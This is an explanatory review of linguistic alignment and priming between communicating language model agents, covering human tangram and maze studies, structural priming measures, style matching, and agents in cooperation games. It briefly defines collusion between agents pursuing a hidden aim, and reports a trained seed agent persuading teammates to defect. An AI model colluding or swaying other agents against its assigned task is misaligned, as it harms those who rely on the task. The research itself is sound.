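# Alignment and coordination between communicating language model agents on shared tasks

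## Linguistic alignment in human conversation and the terms carried over to agents

Linguistic alignment is the growing similarity between speakers' words, grammar or meanings as they interact. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun to look for it among agents, meaning language models that take turns, send messages and act on a task. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, describe ambiguous figures to each other. Under one of their prompts, a description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by an inventory of the figure's head, arms and legs, and shrink to "leaping dancer" four rounds later.

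Several things could explain that result. Each copy had the earlier label in its input and may have just repeated it. The two may have settled on the label together because it had worked. They may also have been following the prompt, which told them to use analogies and shorten their descriptions as the game went on. And because they were copies of one model, trained on the same text, they might have produced the same phrase without communicating. Psychologists have debated similar explanations for alignment between people, and most of the terms and tests that researchers now apply to agents come from that debate.

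A dyad is a pair of speakers, human or model, who talk over one session. Their common ground is the knowledge they know they share, including what they have said to each other. In writing about AI, "alignment" on its own usually means an AI system's agreement with human intentions. This is independent of whether agents share wording. Two agents can use all the same words while pursuing an aim that nobody gave them. Collusion is coordination by some agents that serves their own or a hidden aim at the expense of the assigned task or of outsiders. Shared wording does not prove collusion. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, noted that a person who lies about his position in a game will probably still describe the false position in his partner's terms.

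### Agreement between partners

The best-known experiment on shared labels used tangrams, which are figures with no obvious name, each built from seven simple shapes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of Stanford students with an opaque screen between partners. One student, the director, had 12 figures in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, had the same figures in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. They could talk as much as they liked, and each pair played six times with the same figures in new orders.

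One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth game, the description was "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used 41 words per figure in the first game and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Errors stayed at 2%.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained the shortening by a cycle of presentation and acceptance. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or by letting the next step begin. If she hesitates or asks a question, one of them repairs, expands or replaces the description until both accept it. Later descriptions can be shorter because they rely on what the pair has already accepted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, built a general account of conversation on the same pattern, in which a speaker has contributed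 something only once the listener gives evidence of having understood.

Descriptions shorten partly because fewer figures remain on the table as a game proceeds, so speakers need less information to pick one out. If this were the only cause, descriptions would shrink equally fast within every game, but they lost 4.6 words per position in the first game and only 0.4 in the last, by which time the pair already had its preferred names. Krauss and Weinheimer (1964) is further evidence of another cause, since its speakers shortened repeated descriptions only when the listener could talk back.

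In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark coined the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something, and so on how to see it. Two people in the same conversation tend to use the same term for an object, but in one of Brennan and Clark's studies, people in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only about 10% of the time. Ordinary English therefore did not force the choice, but this difference does not establish that a pact explains it. *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes a shared term that comes from precedent alone (this word went with this object last time) from one that comes from an agreement with the person who used it. Psychologists still dispute how far the effect depends on the particular partner.

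A pact also differs from a convention, which is a form of expression or behaviour that a whole group has settled on, although others would have worked as well. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) maintain this distinction for agents in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, and point out that several other studies of language models use "convention" to mean a pact.

On this account, partners come to use similar language through somewhat deliberate choices. They seldom stop to negotiate a definition, but they choose words by considering what the other person knows and has accepted. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) held that partners' beliefs about their common ground have to match for them to understand one another efficiently.

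### Automatic priming, level by level

In a 1987 study by Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson, two players in separate rooms looked at the same maze on their screens and told each other where they were. Some pairs came to describe the maze as a set of shapes ("upside down T shape"), while others counted along paths from a corner. The schemes were often idiosyncratic, but partners used the same one and rarely discussed it. Garrod and Anderson proposed a principle of output/input coordination, in which speakers form their next utterance using the same choices of meaning they used to understand the last one they heard.

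Pickering and Garrod extended this principle into the interactive alignment account. The account rests on priming, the effect that makes people more likely to use a word, structure or idea soon after encountering it.

Listening activates representations of the sounds, words, grammar and situation that go with an utterance. Speaking draws on the same representations, so the ones just activated are the easiest to use when the listener replies, and the listener tends to reuse them without deciding to. In an experiment by Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000), two people took turns describing pictures, and one of them was secretly reading from a script. The scripted speaker might name the object before the recipient ("offering the banana to the robber") or put the recipient first ("offering the robber the banana"). The genuine participant tended to build the next description with the same structure.

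Alignment at one level then spreads to others. Participants in the same experiment copied the construction much more often when they also had to use the same verb. The proposed explanation is that a verb such as "give" is linked in memory to the constructions it can take, and hearing the verb with one of them strengthens that link. Similarity of meaning also increases copying. Cleland and Pickering (2003) found that people said "the sheep that's red", rather than "the red sheep", more often after "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red". Speakers also tie words to particular interpretations. Maze players who had used "row" for an ordered level, as in "the fourth row", would introduce a new word for an unordered one and say "the bottom line".

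The partners develop a shared situation model, a representation of what they are discussing, including who is involved, where, when and why. Pickering and Garrod regard this as the basis of successful dialogue, and they think people reach it mostly through alignment at lower levels, by repeating words and structures. The partners' models need to match only approximately. For example, two people can disagree about the merits of political parties, but they have to be referring to the same parties.

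Alignment can fail when partners use the same words with different meanings. In one maze transcript, both players said "two along", but one was counting boxes and the other was counting the links between them. They repeated and rephrased their descriptions until the mismatch became clear. On Pickering and Garrod's reading, neither player had to think about the other's beliefs, because each only had to notice that an utterance made no sense given their own understanding of the maze. The information that partners come to share as a by-product of talking is their "implicit common ground". Full common ground takes more effort because each partner must track what the other knows, and people use it mainly when simpler repair fails or when one of them wants to deceive.

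Some evidence suggests that people economise in this way. Speakers under time pressure ignored what they knew about their listener's view of a scene, but took account of it when they had more time. Speakers also pronounce a word less clearly once it has come up, and they kept doing so with a new listener who had not heard it. In the maze game, seven-year-olds kept following their partner's scheme when they should have dropped it, while older children and adults who had failed to understand a description were twice as likely to try a new one.

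Researchers disagree about how automatic alignment is. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) replied that even perceiving speech sounds uses mental resources, so alignment can hardly avoid using them. Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that Pickering and Garrod's priming account ignores how flexibly people process language for a particular partner. Pickering and Garrod also report that priming was weaker between two speakers who overheard each other while addressing a third person, and that people modify their names for tangrams when their partner changes. Pronunciation seems to fit the priming account well, and naming somewhat less well.

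### Social motive, and divergence in ordinary talk

In Howard Giles's accommodation theory, speakers move toward or away from a partner's way of talking depending on their relationship with that partner. The classic examples are accent and speech rate. The theory predicts divergence as readily as convergence, whereas priming should always make speakers more alike. *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue*, a brain-imaging study, cites work by Bourhis and Giles in which speakers diverged when they disagreed with or disliked their partner. The study's own recordings showed no consistent convergence of pronunciation, possibly because the protocol limited speakers to 15-second turns.

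Divergence does occur in ordinary conversation, though apparently for a different reason. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) examined two collections of everyday British conversation, of 6,616 and 95,169 turns. They compared the grammar of each turn with that of the five turns before it, counting the pieces of sentence structure that two turns shared and dividing by the total in both.

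A raw count of this kind means little, because any two stretches of English share some grammar and people on one topic share words. Healey and colleagues therefore built a baseline by keeping one person's turns in order and replacing the partner's with turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection. Any similarity in these scrambled conversations cannot come from interaction. They also adjusted for repeated words, since people who repeat a verb tend to repeat the grammar used with it.

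After those corrections, people repeated their own constructions no more than chance would predict. They repeated their partner's constructions less than chance in the very next turn, where priming should be strongest, and this rate rose towards chance over the following turns. Even shared words were scarce, at about 9% in real conversations from the larger collection, some three points above the scrambled ones. The proposed explanation is that people answer each other. For example, when one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other says "Oh bugger Eileen!", reusing the name in a new structure for a new purpose.

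This is strong evidence against the idea that priming drives conversation in general, but it does not overturn the laboratory results, because the measure pools all constructions and the ones that experimenters favour are rare in everyday talk. An earlier corpus study that Healey and colleagues discuss found that repetition varied with the kind of talk. Grammatical repetition was above chance when people described a route and below chance when they chatted by telephone. Agents working on a shared task are closer to the people describing a route.

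Alignment also depends on the time span measured. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, split each of 650 human telephone conversations in half. The grammatical rules a speaker used in the second half were more likely to have occurred in the partner's first half than in the speech of someone from an unrelated call. Speakers may well avoid echoing the last sentence and still become grammatically more like their partner over a whole call. Shared topics could explain some of this change, because the analysis removed word-for-word repeats but did not otherwise adjust for shared vocabulary. *Who Accommodates Whom* cites research on joint problem-solving in which partners' words and grammar became less similar over time while their meanings became more similar, so a single score for "alignment" can hide opposite trends.

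### What the accounts imply for agents

The human terms lose some accuracy when applied to language models. Kandra and colleagues used "adaptation" instead of "alignment" or "priming" for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their view, a model makes no conscious decision to coordinate, which rules out explaining its behavior as deliberate alignment. Human priming is also usually thought to fade quickly, whereas a model can condition on the exact words of a long conversation. Linguistic alignment between agents is therefore best defined as similarity that an observer can count in a transcript, without assuming a cause.

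An experimenter can help find the cause by replacing the partner while keeping the earlier conversation in the agent's context, or by keeping the partner and deleting the conversation. The accounts lead to different expectations for these interventions.

| Source of the likeness | New partner, history kept | Same partner, history deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic priming | The agent goes on using the old label, whoever is listening | The label disappears and likeness drops to the level of strangers |
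| Conceptual pact | The agent returns to a fuller description and works towards a new agreement | The label disappears and likeness drops to the level of strangers |
| Accommodation | The agent moves towards or away from the newcomer, depending on their relation | The motive may survive, but no earlier wording remains to converge on |
| Shared training | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Deleting the conversation history shows whether the interaction produced the similarity. Because pacts and priming both depend on what the partners said earlier, deletion cannot distinguish them; only changing the partner can. If the new partner is another copy of the same model, it differs from the old one only in what its context contains, so the test is whether the agent treats it as a partner that has not encountered the label. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier studies of vision-language models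 lacked a control that removes shared history and holds everything else constant. They supply one with pseudo-dyads, artificial pairs assembled from speakers who never met.

Pairing a human with a model also tests what shared labels depend on. Jones and colleagues expect such a pair to do better than two models if the labels require each partner to track what the other believes, because people do this better than language models. If the labels depend instead on seeing and dividing up the figures in similar ways, two copies of one model should do better.

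Shorter descriptions are a less certain sign of an agreed label in agents than in people. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students shortened their descriptions because talking takes effort and partners try to keep their joint effort low. As Jones and colleagues point out, a language model has no such pressure unless a prompt or its training supplies one. Two agents could keep using a label they had worked out together and still add fifty words of geometric description. Two agents told to be brief could also both arrive at "leaping dancer" without having agreed on it.

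## How earlier text steers what an agent says and does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token. When two agents talk, each agent's context contains its instructions, its partner's messages and its own earlier replies. Any of these can make a word or construction more likely in the agent's next message.

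Models learn to use context this way because ordinary text repeats itself. A name in the first paragraph of a news story will probably come up again in the third. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described part of the mechanism, a type of attention head they named an induction head. Attention heads are components of a language model that carry information forward from earlier positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If "leaping dancer" appeared earlier in a conversation, such a head makes "dancer" more likely the next time "leaping" appears. The group had strong causal evidence for this in small, simplified models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones.

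Researchers have separately tested whether a model reuses the grammar of a sentence when the next one shares no words with it, since copying words could not explain such reuse. They adapted their experiments from research on priming in humans.

### Priming as a ratio of probabilities

"The teacher gave the boy a book" (a double-object form) and "The teacher gave a book to the boy" (a prepositional form) describe the same event. To measure priming in a model, an experimenter puts another sentence (the prime) before one of these (the target) and records the probability that the model assigns to the target.

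Suppose the target is "The teacher gave the boy a book". After "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", which has the same form, a model might give it a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. After "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", it might give 1 × 10⁻¹⁸. The ratio is 3, so the matching form has tripled the target's probability. (The numbers are tiny because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) Researchers usually report the logarithm of the ratio:

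priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

In this invented case the effect is log 3, or about 1.1. Zero would mean that the form of the prime made no difference.

*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure. The same target sentence appears in both terms, so how common it is in general does not matter. However, the effect should be positive for both forms before anyone concludes that a model has carried over the grammar. If a double-object prime raised the probability of every later sentence about giving, whatever its form, the double-object target would show a positive effect and the prepositional target a negative one. That pattern would reflect a bias towards one kind of prime without any matching of structure.

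### Structural priming in models

Sinclair and colleagues generated about 1.3 million pairs of sentences from templates. Some pairs contrasted the two forms above, and others contrasted active sentences with passive ones. In the core set, prime and target shared no nouns or verbs and contained no words that people associate with each other. They tested GPT-2 and similar models released between 2019 and 2021.

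Most models showed some priming for most constructions, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed it for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 72.1% of pairs for the double-object form, 65.4% for the prepositional form, 81.0% for the passive and 60.5% for the active, compared with 50% by chance. Two older models trained on shuffled sentences showed no notable effect. This fits the idea that models learn priming from repetition in continuous human text.

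Several things changed the size of the effect in GPT-2 Large:

- Repeating words between prime and target increased it greatly, and a shared verb helped more than shared nouns. No overlap came close to the effect of repeating the whole sentence, which ranged from 2.5 for actives to 10.1 for double objects.
- Distance weakened it. When other sentences came between prime and target, the effect dropped sharply for the two forms with "gave" and less for actives and passives.
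- More primes strengthened it, with each addition up to five raising the effect. The comparison was always with a single non-matching prime, so the length of the context also varied.
- Nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" weakened it, and the effect turned negative for actives and prepositional forms. People still show priming after sentences like these.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) applied the measure to GPT-2 Large and seven versions of models from 2023, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. Priming was more lopsided in the newer models. With no shared words, only 26 to 38% of pairs showed a positive effect in both directions, and the double-object form benefited most. In people, priming is stronger for the prepositional form. Shared words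 made the models' priming stronger and more even.

Part of the imbalance came from how the effects were measured. The two targets are identical up to the second noun ("The girl gave the ..."), so any gain for one there is an equal loss for the other. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the tokens after that point, the negative correlation between the two effects in Llama 2's chat version weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

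In people, an unexpected prime has a stronger effect than an expected one, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. One explanation is that people learn from prediction errors, so a surprising sentence changes their expectations more. Jumelet and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. The less probable a prime was under a model, the more it raised the probability of its own form. A prime also had more effect when its verb appeared in a form it does not usually take. The models' weights did not change during the experiment, so the models were not learning from errors in the usual sense. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from its statistical traces in human writing, but say it could be a side effect of something else in training.

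To compare these influences, they fitted regressions to 30,000 items. Repeating the verb had a coefficient of about 1.5 for both forms, against about 0.4 for how surprising the prime was. Neither regression converged, and the predictors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, so these numbers are rough, but much of the effect seems to depend on particular words. Repeated determiners such as "the" also had large coefficients, as did repeated prepositions for the prepositional form. In people, repeating such words makes little difference to structural priming. Which verbs went best with which form also differed between the models and people, and often from model to model.

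These studies measure how a model rates a sentence it is given, but agents write their own. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested writing directly with early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and with Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 pairs of unfinished sentences, 1,000 times each. A model first completed a sentence such as "The racing driver gave the torn overall ...", which encourages the prepositional form, and then one such as "The patient showed ...", which allows either form. Both models tended to use the same form twice, especially when both sentences had the same verb. People behave similarly in the same task.

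The models also carried over word meanings from earlier text. ChatGPT gave a job-related association for "post" 53% of the time after reading a sentence in which "post" meant a job, 38% after the same sentence with "job" in place of "post", and 33% with no sentence. For Vicuna the figures were 32%, 19% and 15%. Both sentences had the same topic, so the 15-point gap between them in ChatGPT shows that the word and the meaning had to occur together for most of the effect.

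Cai and colleagues also found that if a user claimed to speak American English, both models were more likely to answer "apartment" than "flat" when asked for the word that fits a definition, even though the user had written neither word. An agent can therefore come to sound like its partner because of information in the context about that partner, which is closer to Giles's accommodation than to priming.

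*Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), a more recent study of writing, also found stronger priming for the less preferred structure, in line with earlier results. Completions that followed a structural prime repeated more of its words and meanings than unprimed completions did, and the more words they repeated, the stronger the structural priming. If the same holds in conversation, an agent that picks up its partner's grammar will usually pick up some vocabulary too, so a measure of one will partly reflect the other.

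### Matching a user's style

Template sentences are very different from conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took existing dialogues between people and had a model replace one of the speakers from the sixth turn. The dialogues came from three English collections: 707 everyday conversations written for language learners, 1,000 exchanges from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcaster NPR.

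The study tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each of the eight sizes came in a pretrained version, which had only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests and act as an assistant.

For each reply, Blevins and colleagues measured four kinds of similarity to the turn just before it:

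- Length, scored as 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 0.5.
- The rates of nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, scored with the same formula.
- The share of proper nouns in common.
- The share of words in the reply that were new, where a lower figure means more similarity. (Their printed formula gives the share of repeated words instead.)

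They compared each score with two baselines. The human baseline was the original speaker's reply at that point, which shows how much a person matched their partner in the same situation. The random baseline was a turn from another conversation in the same collection, and it serves the same purpose as Healey and colleagues' scrambled conversations.

Across the 48 combinations of 16 models and three collections, the models significantly exceeded the random baseline on proper nouns in all 48, on function words in 44, on repeated words in 41 and on length in 39. In 38 combinations, the models' replies repeated significantly more of the previous turn than the human replies did, and in 30 they matched its length more closely.

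Instruction tuning mostly made models match their context less, bringing them closer to the human level or, for some Gemma models, below it. Blevins and colleagues think pretrained models match their context closely because they learned from whole documents, many written by one author in a consistent style, while instruction tuning rewards replies that add something new. Proper nouns were an exception, since instruction-tuned models repeated them from the previous turn more than people did, while pretrained models were near the human level. Larger models matched their context slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

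Some of the apparent matching and divergence came from the models' fixed habits rather than from their partners' text. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers ("some", "many") than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of the reference turns had a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will usually count as matching. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model overused conjunctions, so it scored as diverging from its partner. The random baseline does not correct for these habits because it consists of human turns.

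In the learners' dialogues, Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. People's turns resemble their own earlier turns more than their partners', so their similarity scores rose and fell with each change of speaker. On most measures, the models' scores did the same. A model that took over from speaker B wrote more like B than like A, which means it was tracking which speaker it had replaced. If it had simply copied recent text, it would have written more like A, who spoke last.

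The dialogues were scripted or came from formal interviews, and the human partner could not react to what the model wrote. Replies were capped at 40 tokens, which is shorter than the average NPR turn, so the length scores for the NPR dialogues are hard to interpret. Kandra and colleagues let two agents talk to each other, so each could react to the other, but they then had no human reply to compare at each point.

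### Stories and contributions to a shared pot

Researchers also use "priming" for text that changes what an agent does. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had agents read a story and then play a public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member does better by contributing less. All the agents were copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta.

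Each agent received 10 points per round for five rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. With N agents, an agent that contributes t points earns

payoff = 10 − t + 1.5 × (total contributions) / N

In a group of four, each point an agent contributes returns only 0.375 points to that agent. Each agent earns 15 points per round if all four contribute everything, and 10 if nobody contributes. But if one agent keeps its points while the other three contribute everything, it earns 21.25 and the others earn 11.25 each.

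Before the game, each agent read that its behaviour "is influenced by the following bedtime story your mother read to you every night". Eight prompts used stories about cooperation, each shortened to about 1,240 characters. The four controls were two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise one's own reward, and no instruction at all. In one experiment, all agents in a group had the same prompt, and each prompt was used in 100 games. In another, each agent received one of the 12 prompts at random.

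The table gives results for groups of four. The third column is calculated from the second using the payoff formula, under which an agent's average total is 50 + 25 × the share contributed.

| Prompt | Share contributed, same prompt for all | Payoff over five rounds, same prompt for all | Payoff over five rounds, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of the old man and his sons | 96% | 74.0 | 63.6 |
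| Story of the turnip | 95% | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Story from the Odyssey | 71% | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Nonsense story (plumber) | 72% | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| No instruction | 55% | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| Maximise own reward | 48% | 62.0 | 90.9 |

When all the agents in a group had read the story of the old man and his sons, they contributed nearly everything and each of them gained. In mixed groups, agents given that story earned the lowest payoff of the 12 prompts. Großmann and colleagues conclude that shared stories improve cooperation, while different stories reduce it.

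The payoffs can reverse even if the stories work the same way in mixed groups. Everyone receives an equal share of the pot, so the agent that keeps more always ends up with more than the others in its group. A generous agent gets back more than it contributed when the others are also generous, but less when they are selfish.

Mixing the prompts seems to have changed which agents profited but left total contributions about the same. Averaged over all 12 prompts with equal weight, agents in mixed groups earned 69.4 points, which by the payoff formula corresponds to contributing 77% of the maximum. Groups with a single prompt contributed 78% on average. The mixed groups also included selfish and nonsense prompts, so the experiment did not test what happens when agents have read different stories that all favour cooperation.

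Agents did respond to each other in a further test, where one member of each group always contributed nothing. The other three cut their contributions from 96% to 61% with the story of the old man, and from 55% to 49% with no instruction. A story therefore affected how willing agents were to contribute at first, but later rounds could reduce that willingness. The stories ranked much the same in groups of 16 and 32 with a shared prompt.

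The nonsense stories raised contributions from 55% with no instruction to 66% and 72%, and one did as well as the Odyssey. Something other than a lesson about teamwork must have contributed, possibly the mention of a mother and a bedtime story. The most cooperative stories added another 20 points or more, but they are also full of words about working together. Großmann and colleagues note that they did not control for this vocabulary or for the stories' emotional tone, and they decline to call the result human-like priming.

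### One agent's arguments

The steering text can also come from another agent during the task. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed one specially trained agent, the seed, among unmodified ones to see whether its cooperation would spread. They call this spread of desirable behaviour "alignment propagation".

Two teams of five agents played ten rounds of the Red-Black Game. In each round, team members argued in turn about whether to cooperate (Black) or defect (Red), and then voted. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three later rounds had higher stakes, and the last counted ten times as much. Each scenario put the choice in a different setting, such as a trade war or a shared supply of computer chips.

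The seed was a copy of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, further trained on cooperative reasoning and persuasive messages written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. In scenarios outside its training, teams of five unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one agent with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6%. Seeds also raised cooperation among agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection and put it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, so a seed can also persuade other agents to defect.

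One experiment tested whether the seeds' arguments mattered by limiting seeds to a bare recommendation, "I vote BLACK". Cooperation with one seed dropped from 62% to 38%, erasing about two thirds of the gain. This drop is the paper's main evidence that the seed works by persuading its teammates. But four seeds limited this way in a team of five produced only 50% cooperation, even though four votes for Black would win every round. Either the seeds changed their own votes once limited, or the figure also counts an opposing team that kept defecting. In both cases, the drop with one seed reflects more than the loss of persuasion.

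Vote counts give some independent support. With one seed in the team, unmodified agents switched from Red to Black 61 times after hearing its arguments and from Black to Red 28 times. Another control suggests that part of the gain has a different source. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent on general reasoning problems that didn't involve cooperation. With one such agent in the team, there was a rise from 25% to 41%, but adding more brought no further increase, and a team of five reached only 31%. The rise with one agent may be noise, or it may come from having a teammate that reasons a little differently. The effect also doesn't require special training, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger 2026 model, did better than the seed when prompted to promote cooperation.

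How far cooperation spread depended on which agents could hear the seed agents. Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with neutral ones in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents meet in pairs to trade resources they need to survive. Trades between two neutral agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, and 38.2% when half the population was trained. Their headline result for this world, a rise in successful trades from 21.6% to 91.5%, compares a population of trained agents with a population of untrained ones. It shows that the training transferred to a new task, but not that cooperation spread. In a public goods game, four seed agents raised the contributions of the unmodified agents from 58.5 to 73.4, a much smaller change than in the Red-Black Game.

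### Whether "priming" names one mechanism

The same formula can describe all of these effects. For a cooperative story, it is the logarithm of the probability that an agent contributes all 10 points after the story, divided by the probability with no story. This measures how much the context changed the probability, but not which feature of the context was responsible. A high score is therefore not enough to call the effect priming, since a direct order to contribute everything would also score highly.

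Structural priming experiments keep the prime's content constant and change only its grammar, whereas the experiments on behaviour change the content, including reasons and instructions. Großmann and colleagues told the agents that the story influenced them, so an agent that cooperated may have been doing as it was told. A seed gives its teammates arguments about the likely result of a vote. The message "I vote BLACK" contains the word the agents had to choose, so it should have kept much of its influence if repeated words were enough to sway them. The comparison is imperfect even apart from the voting problem, because that message was also much shorter than a full argument.

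The effects also last for different lengths of time. Structural priming in GPT-2 Large weakened over a few intervening sentences. In the Red-Black Game, after teams with three seeds had reached full cooperation, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents, and the teams still cooperated in 82.5% of rounds. The software deleted each round's discussion and kept only the result, so the seeds' wording was no longer in any agent's context and could not have been priming those votes. The record of successful cooperation remained and may have been a good enough reason to continue.

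The division between form and content is only partial. Nonsensical sentences weakened structural priming in GPT-2 Large, so even the reuse of grammar depended partly on meaning. The nonsense stories changed behaviour without offering any sensible reason to cooperate. Both effects probably depend on models' general ability to use context, and they may involve some of the same attention heads, but none of these experiments examined the models' internals.

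The available evidence favours treating the spread of cooperation and the spread of phrasing as different mechanisms until someone shows otherwise. A better test would give agents three messages of equal length: the seed's argument, a paraphrase with as few shared words as possible, and a version with the original words scrambled so that the reasoning is lost. If the paraphrase changed votes as much as the original and the scrambled version did not, the agents would be responding to the reasoning. If the scrambled version did nearly as well, cooperation would be spreading much as a turn of phrase does.

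## Convergence of wording over a conversation

The priming experiments mostly measured single replies to fixed text. When two agents talk, each agent's output becomes the other's input, so small effects could build up over many turns. Researchers have looked for this build-up in grammar, vocabulary, meaning and sentence complexity, and the results depend on which they measure.

### Grammar in the two halves of a conversation

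Kandra and colleagues had GPT-4o (August 2024 version) talk to itself under 17 personas, whose instructions differed only in a short description of style. One persona wrote long poetic sentences, another spoke in fragments and trailing thoughts, and a third avoided filler. Two copies of GPT-4o without personas already write alike, so they would have had little room to adapt. Each pair of personas discussed "What makes a day a good day?", which gave 136 conversations. The analysis excluded 12 that ended in repeating patterns, leaving 124.

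Kandra and colleagues used a parser to break every sentence down into grammar rules, such as the rule that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. They then applied the same test used on the human telephone calls, comparing the rules in an agent's speech in the last 49% of a conversation with those in the first 49% of its partner's speech and of the speech of someone from an unrelated conversation. They dropped the middle 2% to keep out priming between neighbouring sentences. They also accounted for how common each rule was and how many different rules the earlier speaker used.

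The score counts only rules that the partner used earlier, so an agent does not raise it by repeating its own habits. The analysis also excluded rules that occurred only once and a few so common that nearly every speaker used them.

In the resulting regression, being in the same conversation had a coefficient of 0.198 for the agents and 0.228 for the human telephone calls. These coefficients are changes in log-odds, so the odds that an earlier speaker had used a given rule were 22% higher for agents (e^0.198 is about 1.22) and 26% higher for people if that speaker was the real partner. For a rule of average frequency, the regression implies that the probability rose from 11.6% with an unrelated speaker to 13.8% with the partner for agents, and from 5.1% to 6.3% for people.

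The agents adapted only slightly. Their coefficient has a standard error of 0.056, which is too large to tell whether they adapted less than people did.

The topic alone cannot explain why partners matched better than speakers from unrelated conversations, because those conversations had the same topic, although two partners may still have discussed the same subject within it. A shared model cannot explain the difference either, because every speaker was GPT-4o. The main weakness is that the analysis records only whether a rule occurred. If both agents went from asking one question per turn to asking three, the score would stay the same.

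### Tracking two agents with Jensen-Shannon divergence

To see when the adaptation happened, Kandra and colleagues used a measure that does take frequency into account. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions, here the shares of each grammar rule in two agents' speech. If P and Q are the distributions and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

where H is entropy, the sum of −p log p over all the rules. Entropy is high when a speaker spreads use over many rules and low when a few dominate. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit and the maximum is 1, which two agents reach if they have no rules in common.

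Suppose there are only two constructions, which one agent uses in shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other in shares of 0.4 and 0.6. The average shares are 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The agents' own entropies are 0.722 and 0.971, which average 0.846, so the divergence is about 0.12 bits. Later in the conversation, the shares are 0.65 and 0.35 for the first agent and 0.55 and 0.45 for the second. The average shares have not changed, but the agents' own entropies now average 0.963, so the divergence is under 0.01 bits.

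In this example, the gap between the agents shrank to a quarter, from 40 percentage points to 10, while the divergence shrank to about a sixteenth. A moderate change in behaviour can therefore produce a steep fall in the curve. The divergence also does not show which agent changed.

For the tracking experiment, Kandra and colleagues generated 520 conversations between two personas, one "smooth and reassuring" and the other "analytical and precise". They dropped 14 that fell into loops and cut the other 506 into sections of 200 words. For each section, they pooled the rules from all the conversations and computed the divergence between the two agents. The divergence fell throughout the conversation, fastest at the start and then at a fairly steady rate.

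The paper does not state which logarithm base it uses for divergence. Its largest divergence between any two personas is 0.69. The maximum with natural logarithms is 0.693, so in that case the two personas would share almost no grammar, which is hardly possible in English. Base 2 is more plausible. The choice of base changes the curve's scale but not its direction.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the test on halves because it has no comparison with unrelated conversations. Persona instructions may have less effect as a conversation gets longer. If both agents moved back towards GPT-4o's ordinary style, the divergence would fall even if neither had influenced the other. A control experiment could have each persona talk to a copy of itself and compare the two sets of conversations section by section. If those also grew more alike, the return to a common default would explain at least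 part of the fall in divergence.

### Likeness at different distances in a thread

Messages throughout a conversation could be similar because agents reuse wording from much earlier messages, or because each message resembles the ones just before it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković et al., 2025) measured similarity between messages at different distances from each other in a conversation. The study ran 30 simulations of a technology forum, each covering 30 days, with agents built on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored open model. The agents had no memory of their own, and an agent replying in a thread saw at most the three items before its reply.

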